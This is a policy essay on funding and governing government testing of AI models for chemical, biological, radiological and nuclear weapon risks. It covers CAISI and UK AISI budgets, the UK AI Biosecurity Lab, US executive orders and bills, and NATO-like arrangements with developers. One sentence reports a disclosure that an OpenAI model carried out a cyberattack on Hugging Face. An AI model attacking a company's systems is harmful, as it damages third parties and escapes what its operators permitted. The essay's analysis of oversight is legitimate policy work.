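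Even a rating that covers only two hazards can hide differences between them. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. That summary doesn't show whether the model could help a beginner with a chemical weapon, a biological one or both. The EU code, which treats CBRN as one risk, could produce the same problem if a developer's report were mostly about virology.

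Giving every weapon its own full category would be expensive, because each would need specialists, tests, a threshold and safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism has identified 151 ways in which terrorists and violent extremists might misuse AI, and its benchmark covered only 26 of them. Biology alone is expensive because it needs laboratory trials as well as quick tests. Steph Guerra of RAND points out in the Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times that even those trials can't cover the whole process, since that would mean having someone build a bioweapon.

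Adding categories can also inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic's Fable model already passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A similarly broad safeguard for explosives would hinder mining engineers and demolition firms.

Separate reporting would cost much less than separate laboratory trials. A rule could require developers to state, for each weapon type, whether they tested, who did the testing and whether the results are secret, or to explain why they didn't test. Developers could still spend most of their money on pandemic risks. For example, a company that could afford 20 months of specialists' time might give one month each to chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and the other 16 to biology. A month is probably too short for a thorough chemical assessment, but it should be long enough to find out whether the company needs one.

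## Who pays, and whether the money lasts

A developer that already employs biologists can decide how to divide their time between weapon types. A government tester first has to persuade a legislature or finance ministry to fund the biologists, and has to do so repeatedly because developers keep releasing new models. The United States and Britain have both included AI-assisted biological threats in official plans, and their budgets since then give some idea of whether naming a risk leads to steady funding.

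### What each kind of money can pay for

An annual appropriation is money that a legislature approves for one year. It can pay salaries, so it suits ongoing work such as testing models. But an agency that relies on annual appropriations can't safely promise a virologist five years of work or start building a laboratory.

A multi-year settlement makes both possible. Britain's spending reviews, for example, set departments' budgets for several years at a time. But officials who fix a budget for three years can't know what AI models will be able to do by the end of that period.

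Governments also announce single sums for new projects, often without saying how long the money has to last. Such a sum can buy equipment and get an institution started, but the institution will need other funding to keep running once the money is spent. Suppose a new laboratory gets £100 million and each scientist costs £200,000 a year, including support. The money could pay for 125 scientists for four years or 50 for ten, with nothing left for equipment.

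Contributions in kind cover only what the donor sells. A laboratory can use computing credits to search genetic data or design a vaccine on a computer, but not to pay its staff or builders.

### CAISI's tasks and what they would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set three biosecurity tasks. The first was to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which became the policy of November 2026. The second was to find a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The third was for CAISI to work with security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of AI models for national security risks.

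CAISI has many other tasks under the plan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, sorts them into four groups and estimates the yearly cost of the staff for each:

- recruiting AI experts into government, $3.5 million
- developing standards and tests, including tests of whether a model gives meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon, $24.6 million
- monitoring new models and running the tests on them, $13.7 million
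- sharing the findings, working on international standards and dealing with industry, $10.2 million.

These come to $52 million. Managers, support staff, computing and outside contracts bring the total to about $84 million a year. For $26 million, a smaller CAISI could run its core tests for the most serious risks, including CBRN weapons and explosives, but would have to drop many secondary tasks.

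The $84 million is a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress consulted evaluation organisations, compared staffing with bodies such as UK AISI, and assumed an average cost of about $350,000 per technical employee. The estimate may be too low for biology, because the institute assumed a test can be used for many years, and Anthropic's newer models are already too capable for most of its quick biology tests. But the Energy and Homeland Security departments would probably help develop the weapons tests, so CAISI wouldn't bear the whole cost.

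### What Congress has provided

The 2026 funding deal gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. The Action Plan gave CAISI a long list of tasks, and six months later Congress gave it no more money than before. Congress broke no promise, since the plan only recommends what agencies should do. But this is fairly direct evidence that an executive document can name a risk without providing any money to address it.

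CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which exists mainly to upgrade federal computer systems. Half of that loan brings CAISI's 2026 funds to about $15 million, less than a fifth of what the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs.

A loan is a poor way to pay for permanent work. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, in February 2024 the fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has favoured full repayment. If CAISI has to repay its loan, the money will probably come out of later appropriations. The fund's income is also erratic. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021, took back $100 million in 2024, and is now considering $5 million for 2027.

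The president requested a large increase in CAISI's budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts the proposed budget at $27 million, with 34 new posts for AI work at NIST. NIST officials put it at $28 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). The gap seems to come from just under $1 million of routine adjustments, which only NIST counts as part of CAISI's budget. Either amount is about a third of the $84 million and would pay for roughly the smaller version of CAISI.

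No part of these sums is reserved for biology. Gates and Szakal list chemical and biological threats among the things CAISI would assess, along with cybersecurity, Chinese models and the general state of AI, but give no separate sum for any of them. In the 2026 deal, Congress instructed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. CAISI could therefore spend nearly all its money on cybersecurity without breaking any rule.

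Recent events push it in that direction. At the July hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants a bigger budget for CAISI, cited OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI tools company. A hypothetical biological attack is harder to cite at a hearing.

The 2027 request would also cut NIST's funding for biotechnology and biomanufacturing by a third, from $57 million to $38 million, just as the agency has to write the standards for DNA screening.

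Congress hasn't yet settled any of this. The House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that this is $119 million below the 2026 level. Any increase for CAISI would therefore mean deeper cuts elsewhere in NIST. The Senate committee's bill provides $81.1 billion for all commerce, justice and science agencies, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither total determines how much CAISI would receive.

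Congress has not passed a regular spending bill, so the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026)). The stopgap keeps military construction spending largely at 2026 levels (The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026)). If it treats CAISI the same way, the centre has about $2 million for the stopgap's ten weeks and can't begin its expansion.

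Annual budgets also lag behind the technology. The administration prepared the 2027 request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Even if Congress approved the full request, it would fund a centre that officials planned with weaker models in mind.

### Whether a statute would make the money steady

No law establishes CAISI, so the Commerce Secretary can change what it does. Howard Lutnick did this in June 2025, when he turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would put the centre into law, making it much harder to abolish or redirect. The House science committee advanced the bill in June 2026 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

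CAISI's budget would still be uncertain. The bill authorises $20 million a year, which allows Congress to spend that much but doesn't require it to, so the appropriations committees could still provide $10 million. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it because he couldn't yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him that CAISI could certainly use more money, mainly to recruit people who could earn far more at a company.

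A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also establish CAISI in law. The bill would require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Naming biology in the statute would make it harder for officials to drop the subject when cybersecurity was in the news, but they could still do the work badly and with little money.

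The Institute for Progress suggests several ways round Congress, such as moving money within NIST. The 2026 deal limits this, because an agency needs congressional approval to cut any programme's funds or staff by more than 5 per cent. But 5 per cent of NIST's laboratory budget for 2026 is about $42 million, so NIST's leaders have some room in principle if they are willing to upset staff across the rest of the agency.

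Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST. It could pay for fellowships and partnerships, but the Institute for Progress accepts that CAISI's core work would still need appropriations. In an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the institute and 25 other organisations asked Congress for more money but did not specify an amount.

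### Britain's Biological Security Strategy

Britain has done better at turning a named risk into lasting commitments. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks, and aims to make the country resilient to them by 2030. AI is only one of its concerns. The latest progress report, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), lists 15 outcomes and assigns departments to deliver them. The Ministry of Defence, for example, must strengthen microbial forensics, which helps investigators trace a pathogen's origin.

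Senior officials review progress every quarter, departments report to a central database twice a year, and ministers publish a report on the results every year. The strategy has outlasted two changes of prime minister. In practice it makes biological security a standing priority, although no statute requires a future government to keep it.

Most of the money that has followed is for buildings. The government has announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for the animal and plant health laboratories at Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. This kind of spending is fairly durable, since few ministers want to justify leaving a laboratory half-built. But by July 2026 Weybridge hadn't reached its main construction stage, and the business case for another centre, at Harlow, was still awaiting final approval, so a government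 short of money could still delay both.

The centres also have more supporters than an AI testing programme does. Farmers, for example, need Weybridge whether or not anyone misuses AI. This wider support probably makes the money steadier, which is a practical argument for funding defences outside the model.

The sums for new technology are far smaller. The Integrated Security Fund, which pays for projects to counter the most serious threats to national security, has allocated £15 million to fill gaps in biological security. An innovation competition has £2 million.

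### The package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government set out a package for AI security. Eastern Eye lists its main parts:

- £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £65 million for biological surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens
- an additional £120 million for UK AISI
- £130 million for two cyber defence projects.

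The funding for the lab and for surveillance makes up the £165 million for biosecurity. UK AISI will spend its £120 million on testing and research across advanced AI, so biology work competes with other subjects for that money, much as it does at CAISI.

These four parts total £415 million of public money, but *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes a package of more than £600 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in credits and other help, which would bring the total to as much as £615 million. The larger figure may therefore include their contributions, though the package may also have had other parts.

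Some of the public money may also have been announced before. The July progress report mentioned £115 million for defences against threats from AI, including the use of AI in biological security. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) doesn't say whether the lab's £100 million comes out of that sum.

The lab aims to use advanced AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats, whether or not AI played a part in causing them. It will start by working to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities isn't among its first tasks. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and with the medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines.

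The government calls the lab the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. Whether it is depends on the definition, since non-profits such as SecureBio and Active Site already work on AI and biology. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, which should help it hire quickly and accept the charitable donations the government wants it to attract. Being independent also means that no department's budget automatically includes the lab, so it may have to ask for money again when the £100 million runs out.

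Stan notes that the announcement gave no director, site or start date, and no period over which the £100 million would be spent. Depending on that period, the money could pay for 125 scientists or only 50 at the salaries assumed earlier.

The table lists the main sums in both countries. Adding up the second-to-last column would be misleading, because a loan, a request to Congress and a computing credit are not comparable.

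| What it is for | Who provides it | Period | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Congress | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Annual appropriation |
| CAISI's testing tools and research | Technology Modernization Fund | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | $10 million | Loan |
| CAISI | The president's request | Fiscal 2027 | $27–28 million | Not yet approved |
| CAISI | H.R. 9363 | Every year, if enacted | $20 million a year | Authorisation only |
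| UK biosecurity centres | UK government | Several years | £1.83 billion | Announced investment, mostly in buildings |
| Gaps in biological security | Integrated Security Fund | None reported | £15 million | Project money |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | UK government | None given | £100 million | One-off announcement |
| Surveillance and countermeasures | UK government | None reported | £65 million | One-off announcement |
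| UK AISI, on top of its existing budget | UK government | None reported | £120 million | One-off announcement |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | OpenAI | None given | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with model access |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Anthropic | None given | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |
| UK AI safety research | Nvidia | None reported | $250 million | Computing power |

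### Charitable and industry funds

Charities and industry bodies can pay for work that no agency is ready to take on. For example, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial with 153 beginners.

But neither funder is obliged to pay for another trial, even though newer models have come out. A government that wanted a new estimate every two years would have to fund the trials from a regular budget or hope that a donor was still interested.

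### Companies that pay for defences against their own products

OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for defences against a danger that their models may increase. Critics can reasonably complain that the companies choose how much to give and in what form, and get a lot of good publicity for it.

Credits also cost a company less than their face value. Suppose a company charges £10 for a service that costs it £4 to provide. Giving the lab £100 million in credits would then cost the company £40 million if the lab used them all, and £20 million if the lab used half. By the time the credits run out, the lab's scientists will have built their software around that company's models, so the lab may well become a paying customer.

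The lab's independence is a more serious concern, because researchers who depend on a company for their main tools may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. There is no evidence of this at the AI Biosecurity Lab, which has only just begun. The risk is also limited because the lab will start with disease detection and medicines. UK AISI is the body that judges the companies' models, and it is getting £120 million of public money. I would worry much more if UK AISI came to depend on credits from the companies it tests.

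The companies' defenders reasonably reply that people who protect the public from biological threats need the best models, and cash can't always buy them. Even a vaccine researcher with a large budget would run into the limits on biology in Anthropic's Fable model, and only Anthropic can lift them. OpenAI's share also includes trusted access to its most capable relevant models, through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Google DeepMind has promised the lab research collaborations and will look to provide access to its own models. It has attached no sum to this help, which could be worth more than some of the credits.

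This reply justifies the access much better than the credits. A government could ask the companies for access and pay for the computing at a negotiated price. The lab would then owe the companies less and could switch suppliers if another model became better at biology. But paying would use public money that could hire biologists, and £200 million is twice what the government has put in. Taking the credits is probably right for now, as long as the lab doesn't rely on them for anything it couldn't replace.

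The lab needs to know how long the credits last, whether it can move its work to another supplier, and whether it can publish results that a donor dislikes. The Cabinet Office's announcement covers none of these terms. Access could also change for reasons unrelated to the lab. For example, a safety pause like Anthropic's in November 2026 could delay a model the lab was counting on.

Compulsory payments would answer most of the critics' complaint. For example, developers that follow the EU's code of practice can't meet their duty to assess CBRN risks by giving away their product. The EU's AI Office still needs public money for specialists who can judge the quality of the resulting reports.

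The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers pay only for supervision, not for vaccines or disease surveillance. A legislature could extend the fees to cover these defences, but it would have to decide how much of the cost developers should bear, since most of the outbreaks that surveillance catches will have nothing to do with AI. Britain has avoided that question by accepting gifts from two companies. If it pays the AI Biosecurity Lab's scientists from the public £100 million and uses the companies' credits only for computing, the lab could survive losing either company's support, though it would still need a new grant when the public money ran out.

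## Which defence arrangements carry over to private developers

NATO allies, like Britain's new lab, depend on help that nobody can force their partners to give, and they have spent decades making that help more reliable. They share intelligence, agree on targets, split costs, train together, promise to defend one another, put troops under a common commander and settle in advance who pays for damage. Hersman and Nelson want governments and AI companies to cooperate on national security in a similar spirit. Some of these arrangements work well with a company, some need changes, and mutual defence hardly works at all.

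### How a company differs from an ally

Unlike an allied government, which answers to its voters, a company answers to its owners, who may want to sell a model that the company's biologists would rather hold back. Allies also have little reason to compete over defence. If Poland buys better gas masks, Germany is a little safer, but a developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

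A company also has customers in many countries but is subject to the laws of its home country. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A similar order could interrupt work at Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use Anthropic's models, even if Anthropic and the British government both wanted the work to continue.

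A company that refuses the government's terms may lose its relationship with the government, whereas an ally that resists a NATO target remains an ally. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant waivers for up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute with the armed forces over how they use its model might therefore need a waiver to keep helping them look for weapons threats.

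### What American policy has asked of developers since 2024

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which contained the most detailed public plan for government testing of AI models for weapons risks. It carried out an instruction in Executive Order 14110, as the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins explains. The text, available from the American Presidency Project, divided the work by type of weapon:

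- The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would lead unclassified testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks. It had 180 days to seek tests of at least two advanced models before their release.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would lead on nuclear and radiological risks. It had 120 days to develop a way of testing models quickly, using secret weapons data where necessary.
- For classified chemical and biological tests, several agencies had 210 days to write a plan, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project.

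The nuclear deadline was shorter, probably because the Energy Department already had laboratories and staff that handle nuclear secrets. Biology had no equivalent, although it was the risk that worried the companies most.

Developers took part voluntarily. If testers found that a model could significantly harm the public, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do, but it couldn't prevent the release.

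NSPM-11, which rescinded Biden's memorandum, is mostly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Its public text doesn't require anyone to test models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although the classified annex that Trump also ordered might.

The testing has outlasted the memorandum that was supposed to guide it because it also rests on agreements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on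 unreleased models.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created another voluntary process. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets a developer ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

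The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models the order covers based on their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. Many general-purpose models are strong at both, but an AI tool that designs biological viruses would almost certainly fall outside the order.

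On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The one-page document mentions biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

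The American AI Security Act would make government testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to show the NSA their most powerful models before releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

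The table compares these arrangements. The last column lists the weapons in the public text or in published accounts of it.

| Arrangement | Who may see the model | For how long | Who can stop a release | Weapons listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum (rescinded) | CAISI's predecessor, the NNSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | No general limit; the NNSA had 30 days for a first evaluation | The developer | All four CBRN weapons |
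| CAISI agreements | CAISI and testers from other agencies | Before and after release, with no published limit | The developer | None |
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | The developer | None |
| White House accord | The company's own team and its outside auditor | No period set | The company | Chemical and biological |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | The NSA | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 | The government, unless it misses its deadline | Chemical, biological and radiological |

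Only the bill would let the government stop a release through a regular procedure. But the June export controls had much the same effect without such a procedure, and in the same month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Executive Order 14409's promise not to create a licensing system applies only to the section on testing, so it doesn't limit the government's other powers. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls, and a legal technology firm sued. Developers would at least know what to expect under a statute with deadlines.

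The bill's deadlines may be too short for biology. A laboratory trial as long as the one with 153 beginners would take 56 of the 60 days available, leaving four to analyse the results. The NSA could run quick tests and consult experts, but its laboratory evidence would have to come from earlier models.

The NSA might also struggle with the number of reviews. If five developers each released a new or substantially modified model every six weeks, the agency would have about 43 reviews a year, with three or four under way at any time, or seven if every review needed the extension. Because developers can release a model if the NSA misses the deadline, Congress could weaken the law by giving the agency too few staff. The deadline still protects developers from indefinite government delays, but a better rule might allow a longer extension when testers have found specific evidence of danger.

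### Threat intelligence

Governments can share intelligence with companies, but this needs more safeguards than sharing it with an ally. In NSPM-11, Trump told defence and intelligence chiefs to build partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that may include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. These partnerships are mainly meant to protect AI technology from theft, including distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers. Agencies could use the same contacts to warn developers about people seeking weapons, but the public text doesn't require that.

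Information in the other direction comes from customers' records. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Most of the scientists a company flags will probably be innocent, and they have a right to privacy.

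Under a reasonable arrangement, agencies could freely send companies general warnings, such as a list of chemicals that a terrorist group has been trying to buy. Companies could report patterns of suspicious behaviour without naming customers, but could identify a customer only if the evidence met a published standard or a court ordered it.

Companies can also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could catch someone who moves to another chatbot after the first refuses him. But the forum can't supply secret intelligence, and a developer that doesn't join won't get the warnings.

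NSPM-11 offers a possible starting point for Hersman and Nelson's proposal for staff with security clearances who can work on both sides. In it, Trump gave officials 120 days to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help on national security problems. Some would presumably come from the leading developers, so the government would need rules to stop them from carrying one company's secrets to another.

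### Classified testing

Classified testing works better with companies than it usually does with allies. A government would rarely let another country take apart its most secret weapon, but developers often give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards reduced or removed. They are willing to because CAISI doesn't sell models, and because they want to hear about a dangerous ability from a tester before it becomes public.

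The nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the NNSA required both the government's secrets and the company's control of its own product. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. If it didn't, the safeguard would cover only Claude, and someone looking for nuclear information could use another model.

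The 2024 memorandum would have made this work more regular. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes the NNSA as leading nuclear and radiological evaluations for the whole government. The NNSA had to test models largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after changes that could make them more capable. It also had to report to the president at least once a year. NSPM-11 cancelled these public instructions, although the NNSA can still test models by agreement.

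CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This could let biologists with access to intelligence suggest more realistic tests. However, a developer's engineers may not have clearances, and they will have difficulty fixing a model if testers can tell them only that it failed, not how.

UK AISI also tests models by agreement with developers. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios, as quoted by CBS News, that working closely with the safety institutes in both countries would become more important as models improved. Britain has less leverage than the United States because the leading developers are mostly American and Britain can't threaten them with American export controls. But joint testing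 lets each government check the other's results, and lets Britain learn about models that British people will use.

### Capability targets

Companies couldn't safely copy NATO's "consensus minus one" rule, which stops an ally from vetoing its own targets. If five developers voted on what a sixth must do, they would have a commercial reason to give it expensive tasks, and competition authorities might reasonably object. A government has to set each developer's targets instead.

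Under the June order, the NSA director sets the threshold for a covered model for cyber risks. A developer can't overrule him, although it can decline to take part. The same method could work for biology if CAISI or another agency set a common threshold to replace the ones each company writes for itself. Developers' views would still matter, since they know what current tests can measure.

The White House accord now has a few shared targets with dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

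The accord is easier to check than the Seoul commitments because it sets dates, so anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company chooses its auditor, and a committee of its own board judges the results, whereas a NATO ally has to explain its shortfalls to other governments. The White House's summary of the controls also focuses on keeping models out of computer systems they shouldn't enter, so it is unclear how much of the work will concern biology or chemistry.

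### Sharing costs

NATO members pay into its common budgets according to a formula based mainly on national income. The formula works because the members have accepted it and can't easily leave the alliance to avoid paying. A company has no equivalent obligation unless a law creates one. The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers are the closest equivalent. Gifts such as the AI Biosecurity Lab's credits are more like a country volunteering a transport aircraft for one operation.

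A formula for charging developers would need a measurable basis, such as revenue. If a government wanted £100 million a year for biological testing and charged developers in proportion to their AI revenue, a company with 40 per cent of their combined revenue would pay £40 million. This is simple, but a small company with a very capable model might pay almost nothing, and a foreign one might not pay at all. A charge for each test would match the cost of testing more closely, but if testing were voluntary, it would give developers a reason to skip the test.

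For joint testing, each side can contribute what it already has: the company its model and engineers, and the government its laboratories and secret data. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed something similar in a draft bill in June 2026. It would have federal agencies set up a programme in which government and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This arrangement needs no formula for dividing the costs, but the government's contribution still depends on its budget.

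### Joint exercises

Exercises carry over easily because a company can join one without giving up control. Under NSPM-11, agencies may hold joint exercises with developers in which teams attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. As with intelligence sharing, the stated purpose is to protect the technology, but an exercise about a weapons threat could work much the same way.

In an exercise, for example, a developer could pretend to discover that a customer has spent two months asking about a dangerous virus and has just asked where to buy equipment. Its staff would have to decide whether to close the account, which might alert the customer, or keep it open while they contacted the police. Officials would practise finding out whether a DNA supplier had received an order, and public health staff would rehearse their response in case the attack was not prevented. Participants might well discover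 problems before a real emergency, such as a company emergency number that reaches a general help desk.

Congress may soon want a part in these exercises. In November members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they also intend to use as a rapid-response body. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, members will draw on contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what happened, according to Lau and colleagues. This could help legislators write better laws afterwards, but during an attack the company would need to know which agency to call first, and the caucus shouldn't fill that role.

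Developers may not want competitors to watch their safeguards fail, so officials can run separate exercises with each company and share only the general lessons. NATO armies have less need of separate exercises because they don't compete for customers.

### Mutual defence

Under NATO's founding treaty, allies regard an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Very little of this carries over to private developers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no armed forces to defend each other, and a company's shareholders would probably object if it suspended its service in solidarity with another developer.

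The remaining arrangement is state protection, which the government mostly provides to developers. In NSPM-11, Trump offers developers help with the physical and cyber security of data centres, along with technical support like that given to arms manufacturers. This could make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model and remove its safeguards. It might also help Anthropic reach security levels that it thinks one company can't achieve alone. But NSPM-11 doesn't commit the government to treat the theft of a model as an act of war.

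Companies could still act together against a dangerous customer. If one developer found good evidence that someone was trying to make a weapon, the others could also refuse to serve that person. Such a system would need an appeals process, because a microbiologist wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to all the best models at once.

### Command authority

NATO governments can place troops under the alliance's commander for an agreed mission. A government can get something similar from a company only through a contract, a law or an emergency power, and each covers a different part of the company's work.

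Contracts cover what the armed forces buy. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, because a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a developer might discover after a sale that its model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. It could quickly restrict the public version, but it would need the government's agreement to restrict the military one. That is acceptable if the contract includes a fast procedure for urgent safety changes.

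A contract with the armed forces gives the government no authority over what a company sells to other customers. The American AI Security Act would provide some, but the NSA would control only the release of a model. It couldn't tell the company's biologists what to work on or move its engineers to another project. That is much less authority than a military commander has, but it is probably enough to block a dangerous release, which doesn't require running the company.

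### Protection from liability

When troops from one NATO country are stationed in another, a 1951 agreement limits the claims their governments can make against each other and divides the cost of much of the damage to other people. Without it, accidents involving those troops could become diplomatic disputes. Companies also worry about being sued when they cooperate. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 already gives them some protection against liability, privacy and antitrust claims that might arise from sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents.

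Obernolte and Trahan's draft would renew that act, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). But a cybersecurity law might not protect a developer that told its rivals about a customer's questions on nerve agents. Congress could add a similar protection for weapons warnings, limited to information the company shares in good faith and for that purpose.

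The protection shouldn't extend to harm done by the model itself. Hersman and Nelson think fear of legal liability is probably one reason companies have taken weapons risks seriously, so general immunity would weaken a useful incentive. The Trump administration also seems unlikely to grant it. Its Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies to account, according to Baker Botts.

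A narrow protection would prevent a developer from being sued for warning the authorities about a customer in good faith, even if the warning turned out to be wrong. Victims' families could still sue if the developer had ignored its own evidence that the model was helping a customer who then hurt people.

### After a developer publishes the weights

Most of these arrangements depend on the developer keeping its model on its own servers. Once it releases the weights, it can't take the copies back or keep its safeguards on them.

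| Arrangement | With a model on the developer's servers | After open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Works with privacy safeguards | The developer can't see what people ask the copies they run themselves |
| Classified testing | Works well | Agencies can test the model without permission, but can't undo the release |
| Capability targets | Work if a government sets them | They can still delay publication, but can't keep safeguards on the copies |
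| Cost sharing | Needs a law to be reliable | A charge on revenue misses people who use free copies |
| Joint exercises | Work well | Teams can rehearse the response to an attack, but not the closing of an account |
| Mutual defence | Mostly fails | Companies can't jointly exclude a man who runs his own copy |
| Command authority | Needs a contract, a law or an emergency power | Forces can run a copy that no supplier can switch off, but nobody can recall the public copies |
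| Protection from liability | Works for warnings made in good faith | There are fewer warnings to protect, and it is harder to say who caused any harm |

Open weights do help testers. Under the 2024 memorandum, the NNSA was to have the technical and legal means to move open-weight models quickly into secure facilities. Its tests of modified models would have been particularly useful for open-weight models, because attackers can modify them too. Even after a model's weights were published, officials could use the results to decide which defences to strengthen.

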